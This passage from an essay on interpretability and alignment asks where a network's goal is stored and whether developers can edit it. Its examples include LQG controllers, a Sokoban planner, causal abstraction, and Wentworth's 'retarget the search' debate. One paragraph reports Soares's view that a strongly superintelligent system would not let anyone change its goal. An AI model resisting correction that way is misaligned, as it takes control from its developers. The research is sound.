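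This advantage depended on what the network had to learn. When the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which lacks the V's symmetry, the hand-built network forgot more than it had when the slope changed, and it no longer did better than the others. The results for the skull were similar. When Lehman and Stanley retrained networks on the region around the mouth so that it gradually opened, the Picbreeder network kept the rest of the face intact, while the conventionally trained network slowly corrupted it. When the new target had an X painted on one side of the skull, both networks degraded badly. A network can therefore be factored for some changes and not for others. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks also made them forget more, even though the original parts were still there at the start.

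A researcher who inspects neurons one at a time could miss fracture, because many neurons could each have a clear job but handle only one special case of the same concept. A clear job also does not imply a separate goal. For example, the hidden unit that stores P times the estimate has a clear job, but it combines the estimate with the costs.

### A network that plans

Researchers have analyzed one trained agent in enough detail to locate several of its functions. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards alone, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. It received 10 for solving a puzzle, 1 for putting a box on a target,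 −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every step.

Its hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid laid over the board. In 59 of them, which Taufeeque and colleagues call path channels, activity on a square means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction. Together these channels hold the plan. The other 37 mostly hold the next move or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

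To check this, they erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing the path channels lowered the proportion of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other channels. Erasing only 37 random path channels, to match the number of other channels, lowered it by 41.3 per cent. They also wrote alternative moves into the channels. The network made the new move 86.3 per cent of the time when they edited the channels for box movements, and 99.7 per cent of the time when they edited the channels that pass the next move to the output.

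The network builds its plan from both ends. One set of weights starts short pieces of path beside the boxes and the targets. Another set, the plan extension kernels, lengthens each piece by adding the square that the next move would lead to or the square that the previous move would have come from. These kernels contain part of a *transition model*, a description of what each move does. When a path runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few squares, so another route can replace it. If two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four more networks that they trained from different random starts.

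The network therefore keeps several functions partly separate. The path channels hold the plan, and the kernels encode where moves lead. Other channels and the input weights supply the positions of the targets, where backward-growing paths start and arriving paths stop. When the targets are in new places, the same kernels build different paths.

The network receives the whole board as input, so it has no hidden state of the world to estimate, and its split is not between an estimator and a controller. The targets account for only part of the goal. The bias toward short paths comes from the kernels, which add only a few squares at a time, so a shorter path usually connects a box to a target before a longer one does. Taufeeque and colleagues found that values in the path channels do not decline for longer paths, even though each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The kernels also extend straight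 paths more strongly than they start turns, so the network turns mainly when it can't continue straight on.

Using this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues made the network choose the longer of two paths. They also strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.4, which stabilised longer paths and let a network trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 board. So the same weights affect which squares a move leads to, how far ahead the network can plan and which of two good routes it takes.

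## Which inferences about where a goal sits are valid

Researchers have to infer where a network's goal sits from indirect evidence, such as good behaviour, a successful probe, an algorithm that matches the activations, or an edit that works. Some of these inferences hold, some need an extra premise, and several fail even in the LQG problem, where one can work everything out exactly.

### From optimal behaviour to an estimate

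If a network controls an LQG plant exactly optimally, and the optimal controller for that plant is minimal, then the network's hidden state contains the state estimate. For linear networks with as many hidden variables as the plant has state variables, this follows from a proof by Zheng and colleagues. They showed that all such optimal networks differ only by a similarity transformation, so a linear formula can recover the state estimate from the hidden state.

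The inference also holds for networks of other sizes and kinds. Suppose an experimenter copies an exactly optimal network in the middle of a run and feeds the copy readings that are all zero. Its next actions must be −K x-hat, then −K (A − BK − LC) x-hat, and so on, because the optimal controller would take those actions. If there are n state variables and the optimal controller is minimal, n steps are enough to solve for all of x-hat. The hidden state determines these actions, so it must contain the estimate. In a nonlinear network, though, a linear probe may fail to extract it.

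The inference is valid only if the network is exactly optimal and the best controller is minimal. When the best controller isn't minimal, an optimal network can leave out the estimate of a variable that never affects its actions. In their paper on saddle points, Zheng and colleagues show that a non-minimal controller at a stationary point splits, after a change of coordinates, into a working part and an idle part, and optimality constrains only the working part. Near-optimality isn't enough because a nearly optimal controller may have no memory. For the example plant, the memoryless controller's cost is less than 5 per cent above that of the best controller, although it carries nothing from one step to the next.

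Even when both premises hold, they imply only that the estimate is somewhere in the hidden state. The network that stores value gradients also contains this estimate, but it has no separate part for the goal.

### From general competence to a world model

An estimate of the current state is different from a model of how the state changes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that one can recover such a model from the behaviour of any agent that is good enough at enough goals.

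Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its rules don't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state, receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If p is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, the recovered probability is wrong by at most

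√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.07.

To recover a probability, the experimenter offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 70 per cent of the time. The agent can press a left button and then try to have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a right button and try to have it open more than k times. It cannot influence how often the door opens, so it should press the button for the more likely outcome. The probability that the door opens at most 6 times is 0.35, so a good agent presses the right button at k = 6. The probability that it opens at most 7 times is 0.62, so the agent presses the left button at k = 7. The experimenter finds the value of k at which the agent switches and concludes that the door opens about seven times in ten.

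The theorem requires n to be greater than 1. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step while its behaviour reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. In their experiments with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

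An LQG controller is not general in this sense, because it has only one goal. Its behaviour also doesn't identify its plant. The controller for the example plant with R = 6 and V = 2 is also the best controller for a plant whose state grows by 10 per cent at every step, if the penalty on effort is about 65 and the variance of the sensor noise is about 1.07.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and cannot see the state. The failure rate δ must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, even though its choices reveal nothing.

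The world model recovered under this extension corresponds to the plant's dynamics in control theory, not to the estimator's x-hat. After the first action, an optimal agent for Cifuentes's test goals can move at random and ignore its observations, because random movement eventually brings it to the door often enough. It needs to know how likely the door is to open, but it never needs to know where it is. Cifuentes also notes that the test goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

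Neither theorem shows where in the network the model is located. The recovery procedure uses only the agent's choices, so two networks that make the same choices yield the same model, no matter how differently they are wired. Richens and colleagues similarly say that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorems also don't help to find a goal inside the agent, because the experimenter supplies the goal each time.

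### From behaviour to a goal

Inferring a goal from behaviour is harder. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes any biases and mistakes. They show that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, given a suitable planner.

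The heater, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

- It wants the room at 20 degrees and plans well.
- It wants the room as far from 20 degrees as possible and always chooses the worst action for that purpose.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces the same behaviour for any reward.
- It wants only to perform exactly the actions that it does perform, and it looks no further than the next one.

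Choosing the simplest description does not reliably rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A planner and reward together determine the behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The last two descriptions need little beyond the behaviour itself, so they are about as simple as a description can be. The second needs only two more minus signs than the first. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest.

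An analyst can repair the inference by assuming something about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and stress that observation alone cannot supply it. Even knowing the planner fully doesn't always determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an agent that chooses better actions with higher probability in a known way. Its behaviour determines the reward only up to a *potential*, a number attached to each state. For example, ignoring discounting, giving a robot 5 points whenever it enters the kitchen and taking away 5 whenever it leaves would not change its behaviour.

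The repair works in the LQG problem because the theorem supplies the planner, but for the example plant the analyst must also know the noise.

An analyst does not always need a unique answer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) works out which actions remain possible in a new situation when the observer cannot fully identify the agent's world model. This is a prediction about behaviour, though, and doesn't require finding the goal inside the agent.

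### From a goal to an activation

Researchers may know a network's goal and still not find it in its activations. Activations change with the input, while weights stay the same once training ends. If a network has only ever had one goal, training does not favor storing that goal in something that can change.

In the network that stores the estimate for the example plant, the penalty on effort affects the recurrent and output weights, but the hidden unit holds only the estimate. An optimal controller with a different penalty would have the same estimate after the same readings and actions.

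This changes if the goal differs between episodes. Suppose one network controls the heater in two episodes with identical readings, but the homeowner asks for 20 degrees in one and 22 in the other. A good controller must heat more in the second episode. The weights are the same in both, so the difference in heating must come from the activations. If the homeowner enters the setpoint only at the start, the hidden state must carry it from then on. If the setpoint arrives with every reading, the activations may represent it only briefly, between each input and output.

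When the goal is fixed, a probe has nothing to learn from because every training example has the same label. Swapping activations between two runs also fails. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that these swaps use only values the network reaches on actual inputs. If all the inputs have the same goal, no swap can replace it with another.

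Failing to find a goal in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network has no goal, or that its goal is hard to change. The one-line heater's setpoint, for example, is stored in a constant that is easy to change.

Successfully finding a goal in a model's activations can also mislead. Language models receive different instructions in different conversations, so some of their activations must carry the current instruction. If training also gave a model an aim that is the same in every conversation, that aim could be entirely in the weights, and a probe that detects the instruction would not detect it. To look for such an aim, researchers could compare models trained towards different aims, or edit the weights and see what the model then pursues.

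### From a matching algorithm to a mechanism

A probe shows only that one can calculate a quantity from the activations. The network may not use that quantity. For example, Saha and colleagues removed directions that predicted a stimulus well, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. Many researchers therefore use a stronger test called *causal abstraction*. They propose an algorithm with intermediate variables and match each variable to some part of the activations. They then replace that part with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

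The matching can involve a change of coordinates, called an alignment map. If the map can be any invertible function, the test is uninformative. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and every output must be reachable from every layer. The network must also be large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.

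The proof works because the activations still identify the input. A flexible enough map can identify the input from them and compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have, even if the network doesn't store that value. After the swap, the map can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm specifies. The map then does the computation that the test attributes to the network.

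Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name Juana. The Pythia models they tested with 160 and 410 million parameters learned this task, but those with 31 and 70 million did not. With nonlinear maps, the proposed algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before training, when their weights were random. With linear maps, the match was nearly perfect only after a model had learned the task.

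The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In another task, Sutter and colleagues could not find a map for one of their three proposed algorithms. The match stayed at about 50 per cent, probably because their maps were not powerful enough.

Restricting the maps doesn't always leave a single explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) used networks small enough to let them list the possible explanations. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It could do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where only one input is true.

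Méloux and colleagues found 85 parts of this network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, each part could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in about 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms, and found 159 perfect ways to match them to groups of neurons, including at least one for each algorithm.

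As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but going beyond about four operations didn't reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large models might behave differently from these toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why it would.

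Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction. They accept that, with unrestricted maps, every sufficiently large network implements every algorithm that solves its task, in a minimal sense of "implements". But they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training. A contrived map is unlikely to help because it has little to do with how the network works. They argue that linear maps are a reasonable choice because later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information, and because explanations found with linear maps have helped predict behaviour on new versions of a task. They don't regard linearity as a rule, since some small recurrent networks store information in ways that no linear map can separate.

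In the LQG problem, a linear map finds the state estimate in an optimal network with a minimal hidden state, and an experimenter can confirm that the network uses it. In the example network, replacing a hidden value of 6 with 12 changes the action from −2 to −4, as expected if the network estimates the state and then cancels a third of it.

The same swap also fits "estimate the state, then cancel half of it", the description for the worse sensor and a different effort penalty. No swap of this kind can distinguish the two descriptions.

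A linear map also does not find a part of the hidden state that holds the goal. The estimate has n entries and the hidden state has n units, so the estimate takes up the whole hidden state. The goal affects how the units change and how they lead to actions, but no unit stores it. Searching for an estimate with linear maps is therefore meaningful, but finding one is little evidence of where the goal is.

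### From a location to an edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested the seemingly natural assumption that researchers who locate content in a network should edit the network there. It used facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, which was small for its time.

*Causal tracing* is a method for locating facts in a model. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and adds random noise to the representation of "Paris", so that the model no longer completes the sentence correctly. The researcher then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. If restoring certain layers brings back the right answer, those layers carried the fact.

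Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts and used a method called ROME to replace them with false ones, one layer at a time. ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible improvement in every layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there.

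Hase and colleagues then tried other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variation. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can then override what the model has stored in another.

This result concerns simple facts in older models, and a goal may behave differently. Locating something can help with editing, as it did with the Sokoban network. But Taufeeque and colleagues knew what the weights they edited did, not just where some information appeared. A researcher can use a location to choose where to try an edit, but still has to test whether the edit works.

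The reverse inference is also weak. If an edit changes what a network pursues, the original goal was not necessarily in the part that was edited. The edit may have overridden a goal that is still present elsewhere and might reappear in situations the researcher did not test.

### A change that affects only the goal

The most direct evidence that a goal is separate from the rest of a network is a small change to the network that alters only the goal. After the change, the network should pursue a different goal as competently as it pursued the old one, and its predictions about the world should be as good as before.

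The example plant shows why predictions need their own check. Suppose an engineer wants the controller for R = 6 to behave like the one for R = 12, which cancels a quarter of the estimate instead of a third. In a network that feeds its action back on a separate wire, the engineer can do this by changing only the output weight, from −1/3 to −1/4. From an estimate of 6 and a reading of 8, the network then applies −1.5 and its next estimate is 5.5, which is correct.

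Now suppose the network has no such wire. The same edit again changes the action to −1.5, as the new goal requires, but it also damages the estimator. The recurrent weight is still set for an action that cancels a third of the estimate, so the next hidden value is 6/6 + 8/2 = 5 instead of 5.5. An engineer who looked only at the first action would miss this error.

The change also has to be small, because a large enough change can turn any network into any other. "Small" could mean few weights, few directions in the space of activations, or little data needed to find the edit. The researcher should choose the measure in advance. If the edit needs as much data as training a new network from scratch, it is retraining. Counting edited neurons can mislead, because an edit that is simple in another set of coordinates may involve every neuron.

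Competence is easier to measure than the goal itself. The researcher chooses the new cost function, so they don't need to guess a reward from behaviour. The researcher only needs to compare the edited network's cost with that of a network trained for the new goal, in situations where the old and new goals require different actions. Some of these situations should be ones the researcher did not use to find the edit. Random changes of the same size are a useful comparison.

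If the network passes, the researcher can conclude that its goal can change separately from its predictions and skills, at least for the kinds of edit and the situations tested. This conclusion doesn't require a recognizable goal module or a single place where the goal sits. Such a module wouldn't be enough by itself either, since separately wired modules can each depend on both the goal and the facts.

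### What several goals reveal

Researchers can learn what a clean edit should leave unchanged by comparing controllers for different goals. If the plant and noise stay the same and only the costs differ, the optimal controllers share every part of estimation that does not depend on the costs.

For the example plant, two controllers are enough to recover the Kalman gain and the feedback gains. With R = 6, the recurrent weight is 1/6 and the product of the input and output weights is −1/6. With R = 12, they are 1/4 and −1/8. The product has risen by 1/24 and the recurrent weight by 1/12, and the ratio of these changes is the Kalman gain, 1/2. Dividing each product by −1/2 gives the feedback gains, 1/3 for R = 6 and 1/4 for R = 12.

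This resolves the ambiguity between the goal and the noise, which remains if we examine only one controller. Swapping the gains in both controllers would give them the same feedback gain and different Kalman gains, so they would differ in their sensors instead of their goals. That contradicts the premise that they share a sensor.

*Imitation and Transfer Learning for LQG Control* gives a general method for recovering the estimation matrix when the plant has one action. The method uses recordings of optimal controllers for several cost functions and doesn't require knowing the cost functions, the plant or the noise. Each controller's matrix is a control matrix times the estimation matrix, and only the control matrix depends on the cost function. Any pattern of past actions and readings that the estimation matrix maps to zero therefore has no effect on any of the controllers. If the cost functions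 are varied enough, these are the only patterns that affect none of the controllers, so they determine the estimation matrix up to an invertible change of coordinates.

In a numerical example, the method used five controllers to recover the estimation matrix of a chemical reactor with four state variables. With this matrix, the method needs less data to learn the controller for a new goal. For a plant with four state variables, two sensors and one action, the recording it needs shortens from 15 steps to 8.

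This kind of recovery uses only behaviour and relies on exact optimality. It shows what the controllers' mappings have in common, but not whether any controller has a separate estimator. A researcher could use the common factor to check whether an edited network still estimates correctly. To find out whether the network has an estimator that stays fixed when the goal changes, they would have to examine or edit the network itself.

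### Table of inferences

| From | To | Does it hold? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal LQG control | The hidden state contains the state estimate | Yes, if the best controller is minimal | A linear network, for a linear probe to be sure of finding it |
| Exactly optimal LQG control | The network has an estimator and a separate goal part | No | A selective change to the network |
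| Separately wired modules | One module holds the goal and another the facts | No | Tests of what each module depends on |
| Success at many goals with several steps | The policy encodes how the world changes | Yes, under the theorems' conditions | Nothing more, but the agent may not use the model to plan |
| A world model recovered from behaviour | A place in the network that holds it | No | Experiments on the network's internals |
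| Behaviour | One particular goal | No | Assumptions about the planner; for the example plant, also the noise |
| A known, fixed goal | An activation that carries it | No | A goal that varies between episodes and calls for different actions |
| A successful probe | The network uses the quantity | No | Evidence that changing the quantity changes behaviour as expected |
| An algorithm that matches the activations | The network works that way | No, if any map is allowed | A simple kind of map chosen in advance, success on new inputs, and evidence against rival algorithms |
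| The location of some content | The best place to edit it | No | A comparison of edits in different places |
| An edit that changes the goal | The goal was in the edited place | No | Evidence that the edit did not override a goal held elsewhere |
| A small edit that changes the goal and preserves predictions and competence | The goal can change separately from the rest | Yes, for the edits and situations tested | Tests in new situations, to extend the conclusion |
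| Optimal controllers for several costs, with the same plant and noise | The estimation factor they share | Yes, up to a change of coordinates, for plants with one action | Costs that are varied enough |

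## Changing the goal of a network with no estimator-controller split

Developers may want to change an AI system's goal because they specified it badly, training produced a goal they didn't specify, or they have changed their minds. *Retargeting* means doing this by editing the system's internals while keeping its competence. The best-known proposal is alignment researcher John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), which argues that with good enough tools for finding out what a network's internals do, developers could skip more complicated schemes and "just retarget the search".

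### What retargeting the search requires

Wentworth makes two assumptions. One is a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world makes some concepts so useful that very different minds will learn them. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly research update, illustrates this with a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box help either a person or a superintelligence predict anything. If the hypothesis also covers something like "what the user intends", a capable AI system will probably have that concept.

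The other assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth defines this as a process that takes any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan that does well on that goal. People seem to have something like this. Wentworth describes a man whose job required him to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderate online debates and ship books abroad by Christmas.

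Given both assumptions, developers would take three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept for the target they want.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search so that this concept becomes its target.

For the first step, the network must store the concept in a form that people can find and the search can use. Wentworth expects that developers will have to build the target from the system's own concepts, and guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express than "human values". The second step requires a search that is distinct from the rest of the network. The third step is the most demanding, because the search must read its target from somewhere developers can change, and everything the search relies on must also work for the new target.

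The example network, with recurrent, input and output weights of 1/6, 1/2 and −1/3, already fails at the second step because it multiplies and adds but never compares plans. Any search for good actions happened earlier, when an engineer solved the Riccati equation or an algorithm trained the weights, and the network contains only the result.

If retargeting worked, it would solve the *inner alignment* problem of getting a system to pursue the target its developers chose, but not the *outer alignment* problem of choosing a target that is safe to pursue. Wentworth would not want to try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to retarget the search repeatedly as it forms during training. Retargeting is still the last step of his plan in the 2025 update.

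### Do efficient searches depend on their goals?

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected in the comments on Wentworth's post that the systems that matter probably won't contain a retargetable search. He sees the claim that they will as a very specific one about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. Search also takes a lot of computation, and a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in generating them. If all ten plans are ways to make money, setting the system to pick the one that helps patients most will still produce a plan for making money.

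Wentworth answered that a search need not try plans one by one. The A* algorithm, for example, finds a short route by first exploring the routes with the lowest sum of distance covered so far and estimated distance left. The rule that estimates the distance left is called a *heuristic*. Shah replied that developers would then have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and that powerful heuristics are specific to both the setting and the goal.

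Another commenter made the same objection using the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win. Suppose someone wanted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. The search could run with the new goal, but the heuristics would no longer help, and the stored table of endgames would be useless. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a whole new learning process.

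Wentworth replied to Shah that many heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful estimate of the route length between any two points. A system could also have a general method for producing such heuristics by dropping constraints from whatever problem it faces.

A search heuristic can work for many goals or be specialised to one, and training on a single goal can favour the specialised kind. A table of the exact walking distance from every square to the exit guides a search better than straight-line distance does, but it is useless for any other destination. Similarly, the number P in the example plant lets the controller act without looking ahead, but P changes with the penalty on effort. How easily a search can be retargeted may therefore depend on how many different goals the system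 was trained on.

Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole system is a single search with a single goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with heuristics for that goal. In the other, which Wentworth had in mind, the system formulates subgoals and calls a search routine for each. A system planning a trip might call the routine to find a flight and again to find a passport, so the routine has to accept many targets. Developers should therefore retarget only the "outermost call", the one that starts all the others, and let the smaller searches take whatever targets the plan requires.

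Shah agreed that a trained network could have this structure and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail in it. But he had also asked why training had not already replaced the part that chooses the outermost target with the concept of reward, if a fixed concept could take that part's place without crippling the system. He still expects systems to be closely tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a minor role.

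The chess objection also suggests that a retargeted system could be less competent than before. One reply was that a system must be fairly retargetable to count as generally intelligent, and that it might pursue good goals inefficiently but well enough. The commenter pointed out that people are general too, yet are much better at climbing mountains than at playing Go. Even a moderate loss of efficiency could matter if developers of rival systems skip the retargeting.

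The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed is the one well-understood case. Its search accepts targets anywhere on the board, but the bias towards short paths is built into the search.

### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith calls a system *cleanly* goal-directed if its goal is separate from the engine that pursues it. In a *messily* goal-directed system, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, and it is hard to tell which parts are goals, beliefs or skills. He treats the distinction as a spectrum, with humans probably somewhere in the middle. A person can reason about an unfamiliar task but may also take a biscuit without deciding to.

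Training in varied environments favours explicit reasoning about goals, while training that rewards speed in a narrow range of environments favours heuristics. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, even though the same rules would fail in cryptocurrency markets. Carlsmith therefore expects even somewhat superhuman systems to remain messy to some extent.

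In a messy system, skill can depend on the goal. Carlsmith imagines two equally fit and intelligent applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities, while Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down however hard he tries. Similarly, if a developer gave a messy system a new goal, its habits and patterns of attention might still suit the old one, so changing the goal properly could require changes throughout the network.

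Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects the first artificial minds to be messy by default, with no clearly separate goal. He thinks a system would resolve its internal conflicts as it became strongly superintelligent, and guesses that it would end up with a cleanly separated goal. By then, however, it would not let anyone change that goal, so developers would have access to the system only while it had no separate goal to edit. Soares is clarifying his view here, not arguing for it. If he is right, repeated retargeting during training would not help much, because there would be no single goal to reset.

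### Which edits to the example network need the split?

The example network is simple enough to show exactly what an engineer can change without knowing how it divides into estimation and control. Its weights fit both k = 1/3 and l = 1/2 (a heavy penalty on effort and a good sensor) and k = 1/2 and l = 1/3 (a light penalty on effort and a bad sensor).

Suppose first that the sensor is good and the engineer wants the plant to settle at a new setpoint r instead of zero. The best action is then

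u = −k (x-hat − r) = −k x-hat + k r

so the engineer adds k r to the action. The estimator must also account for this extra action, so the engineer adds k r to the hidden update as well. If r is 6, each addition is 2. From a state and an estimate of 0, the action is 2 and both move to 2.

An engineer who changes only the action will miss the target. The plant stops moving when the action is zero, which now happens when the hidden value h equals r. But the hidden value can stay at r only if

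r = (1 − k − l) r + l y

and so the reading y must be (k + l)/l times r. With k = 1/3 and l = 1/2, this is 5/3 of r, so the plant settles at 10 instead of 6.

If the sensor is bad, the hidden unit holds 1.5 times the estimate and k is 1/2, so the recommended additions are r/2 to the action and 3r/4 to the hidden update. An engineer who guesses wrong about the sensor will still bring the plant to r on average. The two pairs of additions produce different actions at first, but the difference dies away.

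The engineer can even make the change without guessing. Adding

k l/(k + l) × r = r/5

to the action alone also brings the plant to r, though more slowly, and this formula gives the same answer when k and l swap. Another way is to subtract r from every reading before it enters the network. The network then holds the shifted reading at zero, which holds the plant at r, and the engineer need not look inside at all. A plant like the heater also needs a different holding power at the new setpoint, but that depends on the physics of the room and not on the split.

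By contrast, if the engineer changes the penalty on effort to R = 12, the new weights for the best controller depend on the sensor.

| Edit | If R = 6 and V = 2 | If R = 2 and V = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the setpoint to r: additions to the action and the hidden update | r/3 and r/3 | r/2 and 3r/4 |
| Move the setpoint to r: addition to the action alone | r/5 | r/5 |
| Raise R to 12: recurrent weight, and product of input and output weights | 1/4 and −1/8 | 5/12 and −1/12 |

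Guessing the wrong sensor can remove the whole benefit of the edit. With the good sensor and the new penalty, the unedited network has an average cost of 6.2 per step. The correct edit reduces this to 6, but the edit meant for the bad sensor leaves it at 6.2. With the bad sensor, the average cost is 8.33 without an edit, 7 with the correct edit and 7.33 with the wrong one.

An engineer can therefore make an edit without knowing the split if the edit depends only on what both descriptions have in common. The setpoint determines where the behaviour settles, which the engineer can work out from the weights and the plant. But the effort penalty determines how strongly the controller should respond to an error, and working that out requires knowing how far to trust the sensor.

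### A network that looks for cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) partly redirected a much larger network without finding a complete goal component. The network has 3.5 million parameters and steers an agent through mazes. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese that was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

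Mini and colleagues predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese from three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two routes part. Their predictions were 82.4 per cent accurate, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that the agent would reach it. They conclude that the network has several goals and that different situations activate different goals.

About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid laid over the maze (32,768 activations in total). Mini and colleagues identified 11 channels that track the location of the cheese by inspecting them visually. To test this, they replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action where the routes split changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When it was in the same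 place, the action changed in 11 per cent. The channels therefore mainly carry the location of the cheese, but they also carry something else that affects the agent.

Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in one channel to a large positive value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit did not work everywhere, and it worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

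The measure of success was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps on the direct route to the target, which makes long and short routes comparable. Averaged over all the squares of 13 × 13 mazes, it was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. On a ten-step route with the same probability at every step, that improvement would raise the chance of going straight to the target from about 1.3 to 2.6 per cent.

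Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so parts of the network that the edits did not reach must also respond to the cheese.

In another experiment, the researchers recorded how adding cheese to a maze changed the network's activations, then subtracted this difference vector from the activations while the agent was moving. The agent became much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the vector instead did not make it more likely to go there. A similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent when added but did not keep it away when subtracted, so neither vector could both strengthen and weaken a goal.

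### Did the edit change a goal or a belief?

The edited channel may record where the cheese is. If so, the edit gave the agent a false belief about the cheese's location without changing its goal.

In the example network, actions cannot reveal whether the estimate or the setpoint has changed, because the action depends only on the difference between them. With an estimate of 6 and a setpoint of 0, the action is −2. Lowering the estimate to 3 makes it −1, and so does raising the setpoint to 3. A constant shift of the estimate is equivalent to an opposite shift of the setpoint. The shift has to be constant because new readings halve a one-time change to the estimate at every step.

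A researcher could tell a lowered estimate from a raised setpoint if the network also used its estimate for something else, such as predicting the next reading. Lowering the estimate by 3 would lower that prediction for any given action, while raising the setpoint would not. Mini and colleagues measured only what the agent did.

When a reader raised this question, Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, answered that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as changing its cheese-seeking motivation. By "motivation" he means the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to some place in the maze, which is the cheese's location if there is cheese. He expects any motivation, examined closely enough, to consist of operations that don't look like motivation. *On Goal-Models* also makes the distinction between goals and beliefs less sharp, by proposing that a goal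 is the same type of thing as a model of the world, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be.

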